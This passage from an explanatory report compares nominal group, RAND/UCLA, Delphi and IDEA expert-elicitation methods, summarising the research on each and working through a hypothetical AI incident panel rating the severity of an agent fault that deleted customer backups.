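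In the open meeting, this fact had perhaps a 19% chance of coming up. If turn-taking gives D and E each a 90% chance of mentioning it, the chance rises to 99%. The 90% is a guess, but even 50% each would make it 75%.

During clarification, B asks whether the other customers keep separate copies of their backups, and D doesn't know. The panel also learns that E had counted almost anything imaginable as "plausible", while D had counted only things with a realistic chance of happening. The panel agrees to use D's reading. Everyone then rates again in private.

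| Panellist | First private rating | Second private rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

The median rises from 2 to 3 and the average from 2.8 to 3.2, so either rule now sends the incident to senior management. The panellists still disagree, and A, who assumes that most customers have other copies, has changed their rating by only one level. These ratings are invented, so they illustrate how the technique might help but are not evidence that it does. The standard version has no rating before the turn-taking, so nobody could tell how much the panellists had changed their ratings.

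### Ideas and satisfaction in the 1974 experiment

Van de Ven and Delbecq compared their technique with open discussion (which they called "interacting groups") and Delphi in an experiment published in 1974. As Stephenson describes it, they formed 20 groups of seven for each format at a large university in the American Midwest. Each group had to list what a dormitory counsellor's job should involve. The groups mixed staff, a counsellor, student residents and dormitory officers, and so included people of different rank. The nominal and open groups each met once, while the Delphi members answered two questionnaires.

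The nominal groups produced significantly more ideas than the open groups, with no significant difference between nominal and Delphi groups. Members of the nominal groups were also significantly more satisfied than members of the open or Delphi groups, based on their answers to five questions, including how free they felt to contribute and whether the meeting had been a good use of their time.

These results don't measure accuracy. Van de Ven deliberately chose a problem with no known solution, so there was no right answer to compare the lists with. The number of ideas matters for hazard identification, because a panel can't rate a hazard that nobody thought of, but it is little evidence of whether a severity rating of 3 is correct. Satisfaction is an even weaker guide. Boje and Murnighan's nominal groups gave the least accurate answers of the three formats they tested, yet their members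 thought most highly of the method.

Even the result on the number of ideas has not appeared in every experiment. In a 1975 experiment that Stephenson also describes, Green asked students to list problems with a course they were taking and found essentially no difference between nominal and open groups. But Green left out the discussion step, and the students all knew the course well. A panel whose members each know something different has more to gain from turn-taking.

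Another experiment suggests that most of the technique's benefit may come from the silent writing. In 1969, Rotter and Portugal had students solve problems alone, in a group, or half the time alone and half in a group. Those who worked only alone produced the most solutions, and those who worked only in a group produced the fewest. A company that wants a list of hazards might therefore do nearly as well by collecting written suggestions from people at their desks, though it would still need a conversation to find out what some of the suggestions meant.

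### Rate, meet, rate again

The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, a related method from medicine, comes close to what a severity panel needs. It is used for questions that clinical trials don't settle, such as whether a certain operation makes sense for a certain kind of patient. In *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) class it as a modified Delphi. They object to calling it a nominal group technique because it starts from a fixed list of cases, not from the panellists' own ideas. McMillan and colleagues note that it has features of both.

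The panellists first receive a review of the evidence and a list of cases. At home, they rate each case from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They then meet for one or two days with a moderator. Each panellist gets a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of the whole panel's ratings. The group discusses mainly the cases on which it disagrees, and then everyone rates the cases again individually.

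The moderator doesn't push for consensus. A median of 7 to 9 makes a treatment "appropriate" and a median of 1 to 3 makes it "inappropriate". The treatment is "uncertain" if the median falls in between or if the panel disagrees, whatever the median. *Assessment of the appropriateness of cardiovascular preventive medication in older people*, which covered 450 cases, defined disagreement as at least four ratings of 1 to 3 and at least four of 7 to 9 for the same case.

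This would suit an AI panel in two ways. On the backup panel, A would have seen at the start of the meeting that two colleagues had chosen 4 and 5, and so would have had a good reason to ask what they knew. A panel that stayed split could also report the split, which an average would hide.

A 5, the middle of the scale, can mean either that harms and benefits are about equal or that the panellist can't judge, so an AI panel should give "can't judge" its own box. The results also depend on the evidence that the panellists start with. Fitch and colleagues cite a US study in which three panels agreed less with one another about hysterectomy than three other panels did about heart surgery, where the evidence was much stronger. The evidence on AI hazards is often thin, so two well-run AI panels may well give the same hazard different ratings.

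### Where the technique breaks

Voting is private, but everything before it happens in front of the group. For example, a junior panellist might have to read out an item with the head of their department in the room. McMillan and colleagues warn that people with less power may hold back, and say that organisers therefore usually group people of similar status. Bitsch and colleagues did this on a small scale, separating farm owners from employees where they could. An AI incident panel can't easily do the same, because it often needs both the engineer who read the logs and the executive who knows the customers.

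*Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a 2023 review of methods from other safety-critical industries, leaves the technique off its main list partly because it is not fully anonymous. Fitch and colleagues, however, write that good leadership can largely control the bias that comes from meeting face to face. Showing the written notes without names, as the medicines panel did, might also reduce it a little.

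Clarification can also turn into campaigning. In *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, Burton (1987) had 28 students suggest improvements to campus parking and vote on them before and after a discussion. Two of the students, who were secretly working with Burton, criticised the ideas that had come fifth and sixth in the first vote, which fell to eighth and ninth in the second. In a session earlier that day, without planted critics, the same ideas had finished third and fifth.

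Two determined people seem to have been enough to change the result, although this was a single exercise about parking and the criticism may have been fair. Burton suggests that groups with a chief executive or other high-status member might have to drop the discussion. On the backup panel, however, that would remove the step in which D and E discover that they read "plausible" differently.

Another limit is that the technique handles one question at a time. *MycoKey Round Table Discussions of Future Directions in Research*, an account of scientific meetings on fungal toxins, reports that each question takes 40 to 70 minutes. If an AI panel treated each of MIT FutureTech's ten types of harm as a separate question, it would need roughly 7 to 12 hours for a single incident. The RAND/UCLA method can cover hundreds of cases because the panellists do much of the work at home.

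Finally, the totals from ranked votes don't show how much panellists disagree. Suppose five panellists each rank their top five hazards, with 5 points for first place down to 1 for fifth. Two put data loss first and the other three leave it out, so it gets 10 points. All five put slow recovery fourth, so it also gets 10 points, even though the panel agrees about slow recovery and is deeply divided about data loss.

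The Minnesota Department of Health's *Trainings and tools* offers an alternative in which each member divides 100 points among the options. Someone who considers one hazard far worse than the rest can give it 90 points, and someone who sees little difference can spread the points evenly. But neither method can show that every hazard on the list is minor, because both only compare the hazards with one another. A panel deciding whether to escalate also needs a severity rating for each hazard.

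## How does the Delphi method work?

Delphi replaces a meeting with rounds of anonymous questionnaires. A facilitator sends out the questionnaires and summarises the answers. In a nominal group, by contrast, everyone hears who said what before voting privately.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. In an early trial, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after more questionnaires the range narrowed to 167 to 360. The project was secret, and the method first appeared in a journal about a decade later, in Dalkey and Helmer's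 *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963).

*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) lists four defining features: panellists don't know who gave which answer, they answer at least twice, they see a controlled summary of the group's answers between rounds, and the group's result is a statistic such as the median. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains that anonymity reduces the influence of dominant members, the controlled summary cuts out talk that has little to do with the problem, and the statistic gives the panel an answer without anyone having to give in. Members can still disagree at the end, and everyone's last rating counts towards the result.

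### The deleted backups in three rounds

Some Delphis begin with an open round in which panellists suggest what the questionnaire should cover. The backup panel already has its question, so it can start with ratings. Panellists get a form with the question "How severe is the worst plausible outcome of this fault, from 1 to 5, and what do you know that bears on it?" and a box for "can't judge".

After round one, the facilitator sends everyone the median (2), the range covering the middle half of the ratings (2 to 4), and the panellists' reasons, without names. One reason is that the partner's service came back the same day, and another is that the same fault exists in other deployments. Each panellist also sees their own earlier rating, then rates again.

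| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Middle half | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 4 |

In round two, A and B each raise their rating by one level because of the other deployments. C keeps the same rating but asks in the comments whether the other customers keep separate copies of their backups. E's comments show that E counts almost anything imaginable as "plausible". Before round three, the facilitator checks with the customer team, reports that a third of the customers have no other copies, and adds a definition of "plausible" to the question. C then raises their rating to 3, and E lowers theirs to 4.

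In the original procedure, fewer people had to give reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which only people whose answers fell outside the middle half had to defend or reconsider them. On the backup panel, those people would be A and E, since D's 4 is just inside the range. If only D had known about the other deployments, the rest of the panel might never have learned of them. With five panellists, asking everyone takes little extra effort.

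### Why a second answer might be better

The usual explanation for Delphi's benefits is the "theory of errors". People who know little about a question tend to move towards the group's median when they see it, while people who know more tend to keep their original answers. The group's answer then shifts towards those of its better-informed members and, if they are right, towards the truth.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. Two well-informed panellists give estimates averaging 100 and three others give estimates averaging 200, so the group's average is 160. If the three then move halfway towards 160, their own average falls to 180, and

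new group average = (2 × 100 + 3 × 180) ÷ 5 = 148

The group is now closer to the truth, although nobody has learned anything about the subject itself.

A median is harder to shift than an average. On a panel of five, it rises only if someone at or below it moves above it. If the backup panel saw only numbers, A might go from 1 to 2 and E from 5 to 4, but the median would still be 2. B and C are already at the median, so they would have no reason to move. The theory also works badly here because D and E know the most and are well above the median, so they may feel pressure to lower their ratings.

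### Dalkey's experiments and a later test

Dalkey tested the method at RAND in 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. Participants estimated figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, saw the group's median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and estimated again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51, and was equally accurate on 80. In each of the 11 groups, the median improved at least as often as it worsened.

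The students who kept their first answers had generally been more accurate than those who changed them, as the theory predicts. But this accounted for only part of the improvement. Among students equally far from the median, those who had started further from the truth also tended to move further. Dalkey couldn't explain this pull toward the truth, which was much weaker than the pull toward the median.

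Some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. To check, Dalkey had two groups answer a second time without feedback, one after a day and the other after half an hour. Their medians improved on 13 of 40 questions and got worse on 16. When both groups then received feedback, their medians improved on 15 questions and got worse on 11, which is a fairly small gain.

A later experiment found more benefit from reconsidering an answer. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, asked groups to forecast economic and political events under three conditions, two with different kinds of feedback and one with none. Accuracy rose in all three. They concluded that the results generally support the theory of errors, but that different processes seemed to produce similar gains. Political forecasts may give people more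 to reconsider than guesses about telephones do. An AI panel that lacks time for a full Delphi might still gain something by asking its members to reconsider their ratings the next day.

These results, too, apply better to probabilities than to severity ratings, which are partly value judgements. Dalkey thought such judgements might have no true answer, and suggested weaker checks, such as whether two similar groups give similar results. An AI company could run this check by having two similar panels rate the same incident.

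### Numbers or reasons

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) lists individual estimates, summary statistics and arguments as possible feedback between rounds. Numbers are easier to prepare than arguments, and it is surprisingly hard to show that arguments help. In one of Dalkey's experiments, one group saw a summary of the reasons for outlying answers, and its answers were no more accurate than those of a control group that saw only numbers.

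Bolger and colleagues put more pressure on people to change their minds. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, then showed them between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons. For everyone, two-thirds of those answers contradicted their own. Even so, people changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and the changes made answers worse about as often as better. The yes-or-no format may have made people less willing to change their answers, because it doesn't let anyone move halfway.

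In both experiments, however, people mostly received more opinions. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried adding a relevant fact to the usual numbers. People changed more of their answers, and accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount. Whether other deployments exist and how many customers have no other copies are facts of this kind. The result suggests that a severity questionnaire should ask for facts as well as opinions, and that between rounds the facilitator should look up what the panellists say they don't know.

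### When to stop, and what counts as consensus

A Delphi can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the panel reaches consensus, or when the answers stop changing. Khodyakov and colleagues advise choosing the rule in advance and write that two or three rounds are generally enough. With a consensus rule, panellists who are tired of the exercise can end it by agreeing with the others. A stability rule avoids this because a panel split between ratings of 2 and 4 can stop once nobody is changing their rating, and report the split.

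"Consensus" can mean many things. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined it as a percentage of panellists agreeing. The threshold was usually 70%, 75% or 80%, but ranged from 40% to 100%. Some studies counted only people who chose the same point on the scale, and others counted neighbouring points together. The backup panel's final ratings of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 pass some plausible rules and fail others:

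| Rule | Backup panel | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% choose the same level | 40% | No |
| At least 70% choose 4 or 5 | 40% | No |
| At least 70% choose one of two neighbouring levels | 80% | Yes |
| Everyone is within one level of the median | 100% | Yes |

A facilitator who picks the consensus rule after seeing the ratings can therefore get either answer, so the panel should fix the rule before round one. Researchers often skip this step. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that the share of studies that defined consensus in advance ranged from about 43% to 89%, depending on the review.

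Even when a panel reaches consensus under a good rule, agreement among people who have seen one another's ratings is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among people who haven't. In Dalkey's first rounds, groups whose answers were close together tended to be more accurate. After feedback, the answers moved much closer together, but accuracy improved by less than the closer agreement would suggest. A panel should therefore report its round-one ratings along with the final ones.

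### Where Delphi breaks

Some panellists drop out, and Khodyakov and colleagues write that losing half or more of them is not rare. Dropout can change what a consensus rule means. In *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*, a 70% threshold meant 12 of 16 people in the first round, 8 of 11 in the second and 9 of 12 in the third. Dropout can also change the result. If E left after round one, the average of the remaining ratings would be 2.25 instead of 2.8. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend recruiting more people than the panel needs, asking few questions and sending reminders. A facilitator can also calculate the result with and without the last ratings of those who left.

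Panellists who stay may drift towards the middle without having learned anything, even though their answers are anonymous. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that pressure towards consensus remains in Delphi, and that panellists may take a confident answer as a sign of status even when confidence is a poor guide to expertise. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view if they saw that over 75% of the group agreed. Dalkey hoped to weaken this pressure by telling people only where they ranked in the group, so that they had no median to aim for. When he and his colleagues tried this in 1970, it did no better than the usual feedback.

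A simpler remedy is to ask everyone who changes a rating to write down why. The facilitator can then see who learned something new ("I didn't know about the other deployments") and who followed the group ("everyone else said 2"). The summary should also give a minority's reasons in full, even if the minority is one person. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate in varied groups that protect the minority's opinion.

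The facilitator has a lot of power over what the panellists learn. *The Delphi method*, from the OTexts forecasting textbook, points out that panellists never meet, so they depend on the facilitator to pass on important information. A facilitator might summarise "The same fault exists in other deployments" as "one panellist is worried about other customers", which leaves out the fault. Outsiders often can't check for this, because 62% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review did not report how they analysed written comments. A second person could compare the summary with the original comments before it goes out. A panel of five could also read all the comments word for word, although colleagues may then recognise one another's writing.

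Finally, panellists can misread a question, and nobody is there to correct them. On the backup panel, E's reading of "plausible" affected two rounds of ratings, while the nominal group resolved the misunderstanding in one conversation. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend first testing the questionnaire on a few people similar to the panellists. The facilitator can also reword a question between rounds, but panellists are then rating a slightly different question, and some apparent changes of mind may come from the new wording.

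### When a "Delphi" includes a meeting

Letting participants talk is another way to deal with misread questions. Many researchers do this and still call the method a Delphi. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, 43% of the studies were self-described "modified" Delphis, a label that covered anything from an online questionnaire to a face-to-face meeting. Participants met in 16% of all the studies. The RAND/UCLA method is one of the variants in which participants meet.

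Such studies use estimate-talk-estimate, the general name for formats with private ratings before and after a discussion. A good result from one is not good evidence for anonymous questionnaires, because the discussion may be the main reason for it. If a senior member dominates the discussion, that is not evidence against anonymous questionnaires either.

RAND's online system ExpertLens is meant to combine anonymity with discussion. Panellists answer the questions and see how their answers compare with the group's. They then discuss the differences on a moderated message board, partly or fully anonymously, and answer again. D could ask on the board what the person who chose 5 means by "plausible", and E could reply without giving a name.

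## How does the IDEA protocol work?

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) combines Delphi's private estimates with a discussion. Each panellist investigates the question alone and makes a private estimate. The panel then discusses the estimates with a facilitator, everyone makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. IDEA is a form of estimate-talk-estimate with its own rules for wording questions and combining answers.

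Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea, Victoria Hemming and colleagues, mostly at the University of Melbourne, developed IDEA after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions (how to keep out pests and diseases). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) reports that researchers spent about ten years testing individual steps in public health, ecology and conservation. The Melbourne team then refined the whole protocol in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) presents the results for geopolitical events. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) reports later uses, including river management and purchasing decisions at Australia's Department of Defence. *A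 Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to estimate risks from AI.

Most of IDEA's parts are older than the protocol. In *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, Hanea and Hemming trace the repeated rounds to Delphi, the long facilitated discussion to meetings that aim for a shared judgement, and the final calculation to methods that average individual answers. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) attributes the discussion stage to the Sheffield method, in which a facilitator leads a group discussion. IDEA does not aim for consensus, so panellists can still disagree at the end.

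### Choosing the panel and the questions

Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people, although the evidence they cite suggests that groups improve little beyond 6 to 12. In the Great Barrier Reef study, the combined estimates of all 58 people who finished were no better than those of an average group of five to nine. But 18 of the original 76 participants dropped out before the end, and a panel of five, like the one in the backup case, would fall below that size if even one member left.

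The main requirement for joining is being able to understand the questions, because seniority is a poor guide to accuracy. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to seek variety in age, gender, culture, education and specialisation, hoping to get different ways of thinking. This may be difficult for AI panels. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants said that only people who know both a field of risk and AI development can give meaningful estimates, and that such people are rare. IDEA is less strict, so a backup engineer who knows little about AI agents could join and learn about them in the discussion.

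The questions should be about facts that someone could in principle check, and should specify a time, a place and units. For example, "How many customers will lose backups to this fault by June 30 if nobody repairs it?" is much better than "How dangerous is this fault?", which is too vague. At least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the draft questions for ambiguous wording.

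At an introductory meeting, the facilitator explains the process and tells members that they must not discuss the questions with one another before the discussion stage, but can consult anyone else. On the backup panel, A could call the customer team and learn about the other deployments before making a first estimate. An AI company would have to decide whom panellists may call about a confidential incident.

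Hemming and colleagues also suggest holding back background data until after the first estimates, because people anchor on the figures they see. An incident panel needs the logs for its first estimates, but the facilitator could hold back the severity ratings of similar past incidents.

### Lowest, highest, then best guess

IDEA has one set of questions for quantities and another for probabilities:

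| Step | Quantity | Probability of an event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest plausible value | Lowest plausible probability |
| 2 | Highest plausible value | Highest plausible probability |
| 3 | Best guess | Best guess |
| 4 | Confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest | (no fourth step) |

In Hanea and Hemming's version, the first three questions begin with "Realistically", which discourages useless answers such as "between 0% and 100%". Panellists also write down their reasons.

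Panellists give their bounds before their best guess so that they think about both extremes. To give a low figure, a panellist has to think of reasons why the truth might be low, and then do the same for a high one. Someone who starts with a best guess may anchor on it and choose bounds that are too close to it. In three online experiments with American and Canadian adults, however, asking for the bounds first made best guesses only slightly more accurate overall and did not improve the intervals.

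*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence for the fourth question. Experts usually give intervals that are too narrow. In the older three-point procedure, the organiser sets the confidence level, for example by asking for bounds that the expert is 80% sure contain the true value. In the four-step version, experts choose their bounds first and then say how sure they are.

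Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts in health or ecology. Intervals that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but much less than in earlier research. Two of the studies suggest that the four-step version reduces overconfidence more than the three-point version. The estimated difference was 0.61 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing.

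Panellists normally choose a confidence level between 50% and 100%. A lower figure would mean they think the truth is more likely to be outside their interval than inside it, which they rarely believe.

The probability version has no fourth step because that step would ask people how confident they are in a probability, which is hard to answer. It is also hard to say exactly what the bounds mean for a one-off event. The fault will either delete another customer's backups by June or not, and nobody will observe a "true" probability of 20%. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the main purpose of these bounds is to improve the best guess. The bounds also give a rough idea of how unsure each person is.

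### Putting everyone on the same confidence level

With the four-step question, one panellist may give an interval with 60% confidence and another with 90%. The second interval may be wider only because that panellist wanted to be surer of it. Before showing the intervals to the group, the facilitator therefore converts them all to a common level, usually 80% or 90%:

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

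Here L, U and B are the panellist's lowest value, highest value and best guess, C is the panellist's stated confidence, and S is the common level.

Suppose C, from the backup panel, estimates what share of the other customers have no second copy of their backups. C's lowest value is 10%, the highest is 40%, the best guess is 20%, and C is 60% confident. To convert this to 80%, the facilitator multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80/60, or about 1.33:

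lower = 20 − (20 − 10) × 80/60 = 6.7%

upper = 20 + (40 − 20) × 80/60 = 46.7%

The best guess stays at 20%.

The formula sometimes produces a bound below 0% or above 100%, which the facilitator then sets to 0% or 100% respectively. For example, if C had given a lowest value of 2%, a best guess of 10% and 50% confidence, the lower bound would be 10 − 8 × 80/50, or −2.8%, and the facilitator would set it to 0%.

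The formula assumes that an interval widens in proportion to confidence, which is only an approximation. If C's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the distances from the best guess to each bound would grow by a factor of about 1.52, and the interval would run from 4.8% to 50.5%. Hemming and colleagues use the simpler formula because it is easy to explain, and they report that more complex methods make little difference to the graphs or the discussion. Panellists can correct a converted interval in the second round if it doesn't match what they believe.

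The approximation is worse for quantities that could vary enormously, such as financial losses. Suppose a panellist is 60% confident that the fault will cost between $200,000 and $40 million, with a best guess of $3 million. When the formula widens this range to 80% confidence, it gives a lower bound of −$733,000, which the facilitator raises to zero. The range now includes no loss at all, although the panellist's own lower bound was $200,000. Doing the same calculation with logarithms would give a more sensible lower bound of about $81,000.

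### Feedback, discussion and the second estimate

The facilitator sends everyone a graph showing each person's best guess and interval under a code name, together with the group's average and the written reasons. The panel then discusses the estimates and reasons in a meeting, on a call or in writing. Members share evidence, question one another's reasoning and check whether everyone has understood the question the same way. Hemming and colleagues suggest that the facilitator pick contrasting estimates and ask, "What could occur that would lead the estimates to be high (or low)?"

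Discussion can also catch simple mistakes. One question in the reef study asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would find per two-minute search. In one group, all but one person expected 0.5 or fewer, but the remaining estimate pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* quotes a participant who realised that an estimate of 60 was wrong and changed it to 0.6. Two other questions were ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the data had checked them, so the facilitator clarified them before the second round.

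Suppose the backup panel has to estimate the probability that the fault deletes another customer's backups within six months if nobody repairs it. Each cell shows the lowest probability, the best guess and the highest, in percent:

| Panellist | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 3 / 10 | 5 / 10 / 30 |
| B | 1 / 5 / 15 | 10 / 20 / 40 |
| C | 2 / 8 / 20 | 10 / 25 / 45 |
| D | 15 / 35 / 60 | 15 / 30 / 55 |
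| E | 20 / 60 / 90 | 20 / 40 / 70 |
| Average | 8 / 22 / 39 | 12 / 25 / 48 |

The facilitator asks what could make the probability high, and D mentions the other deployments. The facilitator then asks what could make it low, and A explains that the agent deletes backups only when a disk is nearly full, which D and E did not know. Everyone estimates again in private.

The average best guess rises only from 22% to 25%, because the first average already included D's and E's high estimates. The range of guesses narrows much more, from 3–60% to 10–40%. The panel could have got a similar average without talking, but it would not have known why its members disagreed.

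In the usual version, the facilitator averages the lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately, as in the table. The facilitator can also combine them in other ways, such as giving more weight to people with a good record. Estimates from people who leave after the first round don't count towards the final average. The remaining participants review the result. The report should show their individual second estimates next to the average so that readers can see how much disagreement remains.

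Panellists don't have to change their minds. In the reef study, the typical participant changed their best guess on only three of 13 questions and their interval on seven. This is some evidence that the discussion did not simply push everyone towards the group's view, although it could also mean that people were too attached to their first estimates.

### Spreading points over severity levels

IDEA's standard questions don't fit a severity rating from 1 to 5. The rescaling formula could produce a level of 2.7, and the step from level 1 to level 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5. More fundamentally, Hemming and colleagues designed IDEA for questions of fact, and severity is partly a value judgement.

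One solution is to ask about something measurable, such as financial loss or the number of people hurt, and then look up the level in written criteria. This stays close to the protocol researchers have tested, but it works only for types of harm with numerical criteria.

For other harms, each panellist could spread 100 points over the five levels to show how likely they think each one is, as in MIT FutureTech's survey. The Sheffield method has a similar technique called the "roulette method". *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes it as placing chips in bins to form a histogram (a bar chart of how likely each range of values is).

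The question also needs a time limit. For the deleted backups, it could be "How severe will the worst harm from this fault be over the next 12 months if nobody repairs it?" Level 1 includes no harm at all. B might answer in three steps:

1. **Lowest realistic level:** 1, because the fault may never delete anything again.
2. **Highest realistic level:** 4, because the agent might delete the backups of a company that runs an essential service.
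3. **Points:** 100 points spread over the five levels, with reasons.

B then hears about the other deployments in the discussion, raises the highest realistic level to 5 and spreads the points again:

| B's points | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 40 | 45 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Second estimate | 10 | 30 | 40 | 17 | 3 | 60 |

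If B had to choose a single level, B would probably move from 2 to 3. The points also show that B still sees a 40% chance that the harm stays at level 1 or 2, and a small chance of catastrophe. The facilitator can average the panel's points for each level, and the averages will still add up to 100.

D and E's different readings of "plausible" also matter less in this version, because each can give an unlikely outcome a few points and the final answer no longer depends on a cut-off.

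However, the company would need a new escalation rule, because there would no longer be a single panel rating to compare with the old threshold of 3. It could, for example, tell senior management whenever the average probability of level 3 or higher is at least 20%. B's first estimate alone would fall below 20%, and the second would be well above it. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, because the protocol doesn't set one.

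Parts of this adaptation have some support. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), participants saw the full range of possible answers divided into intervals and estimated how likely each was to contain the truth. This worked better than asking for a conventional 90% interval, however wide the divisions were. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 79% of the 272 AI experts completed all three rounds, which suggests that experts can handle questions of this kind. But that study used Delphi, not IDEA, and completing the rounds doesn't show that the answers were accurate.

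The combination appears to be untested. Hemming and colleagues write that the basic protocol was not designed to produce a probability distribution on its own. It is unclear whether asking for the lowest and highest levels first improves the points, whether two rounds of IDEA make them better calibrated, or whether people interpret "severe" as consistently as a range of numbers. A company could start to find out by recording the points and checking 12 months later how much harm had occurred. It would have to leave out faults it had repaired, since the question assumes that nobody repairs them.

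### Tired experts, senior voices and the facilitator

For each question, panelists using IDEA give at least three numbers, with reasons, and they do this twice, whereas an ordinary vote requires only one number. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. A panel that rated MIT FutureTech's ten types of harm separately would reach 20 questions with two incidents.

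AI risk models can require many estimates from each expert. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a single model of ransomware attacks that required 50, each with an interval and reasons. The experts worked in their own time, so they could spread the work out, but tired people may still start copying their previous answers. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* points out that test questions for measuring each expert's accuracy add to the work. A panel with a long list of questions could split it between two groups, or use IDEA only for the questions that affect a decision.

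The discussion can also reintroduce the influence of rank. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that people in face-to-face discussions often have to reveal which estimate is theirs, which exposes them to pressure from dominant members. Others may not defend their estimates because they want to stay anonymous. Hanea and colleagues argue that the anonymous second estimate largely solves these problems.

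That is probably true of the pressure to agree in public, but making the second estimate private doesn't help the group learn a fact that D was too hesitant to mention. The written reasons from the first round are better protection, because everyone can already see D's reason. A written discussion under code names would also help, but Hemming and colleagues warn that remote discussions can be less engaging and may leave disagreements unresolved.

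A lot therefore depends on the facilitator, who has to draw out reasons from both ends of the range, stop one person from taking over and explain the rescaling to people who may distrust it. Hemming and Burgman mention the cost of hiring a trained facilitator as a possible reason conservation projects rarely use such methods. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, ran the cybersecurity study's workshop. An AI company can probably afford to train someone, but it may struggle to find an employee who has no stake in the rating and is willing to interrupt an executive.

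## Which format gives the most accurate judgements?

No format has clearly beaten the others on accuracy. Delphi has usually done better than open meetings, but often only slightly, and experiments comparing it with other structured formats have had conflicting results. The evidence is somewhat better for a procedure that several formats share, in which people answer privately, learn what the others think and why, and then answer privately again.

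Instead of using any of the four formats, a company can ask five people for private ratings and average them, which takes no meeting or second questionnaire. A format that is no more accurate than this simple average may still be useful for other reasons, such as finding out why people disagree.

### Delphi against meetings and simple averages

In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright counted how often Delphi groups gave better answers than the alternatives. Delphi groups did better than simple averages in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than open discussion in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured formats.

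Delphi's score of 12 to 2 against a simple average is much stronger evidence than its score of 5 to 1 against open discussion. If Delphi were exactly as accurate as the alternative, each study would be like a coin toss. A score at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would then come up about 1% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time, so the win over open discussion could easily be luck. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, removed two papers from the open discussion comparison that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, which left a score of 3 to 1 with two ties.

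A count of wins also doesn't show how large they were. *Improving deliberation* reports that in Sniezek's experiment with the campus shop's sales, Delphi reduced the error by 2.3% compared with the simple average, and discussion until everyone agreed reduced it by 0.8%. If the simple average missed by $1,000, Delphi would miss by $977, which counts as a win, but few companies would run several rounds of questionnaires for so small an improvement.

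*Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, notes that validation studies were few and often left out relevant conditions. This can make it hard to tell what the panellists saw between rounds, or why one Delphi worked and another didn't.

### Three formats and a market on ten questions

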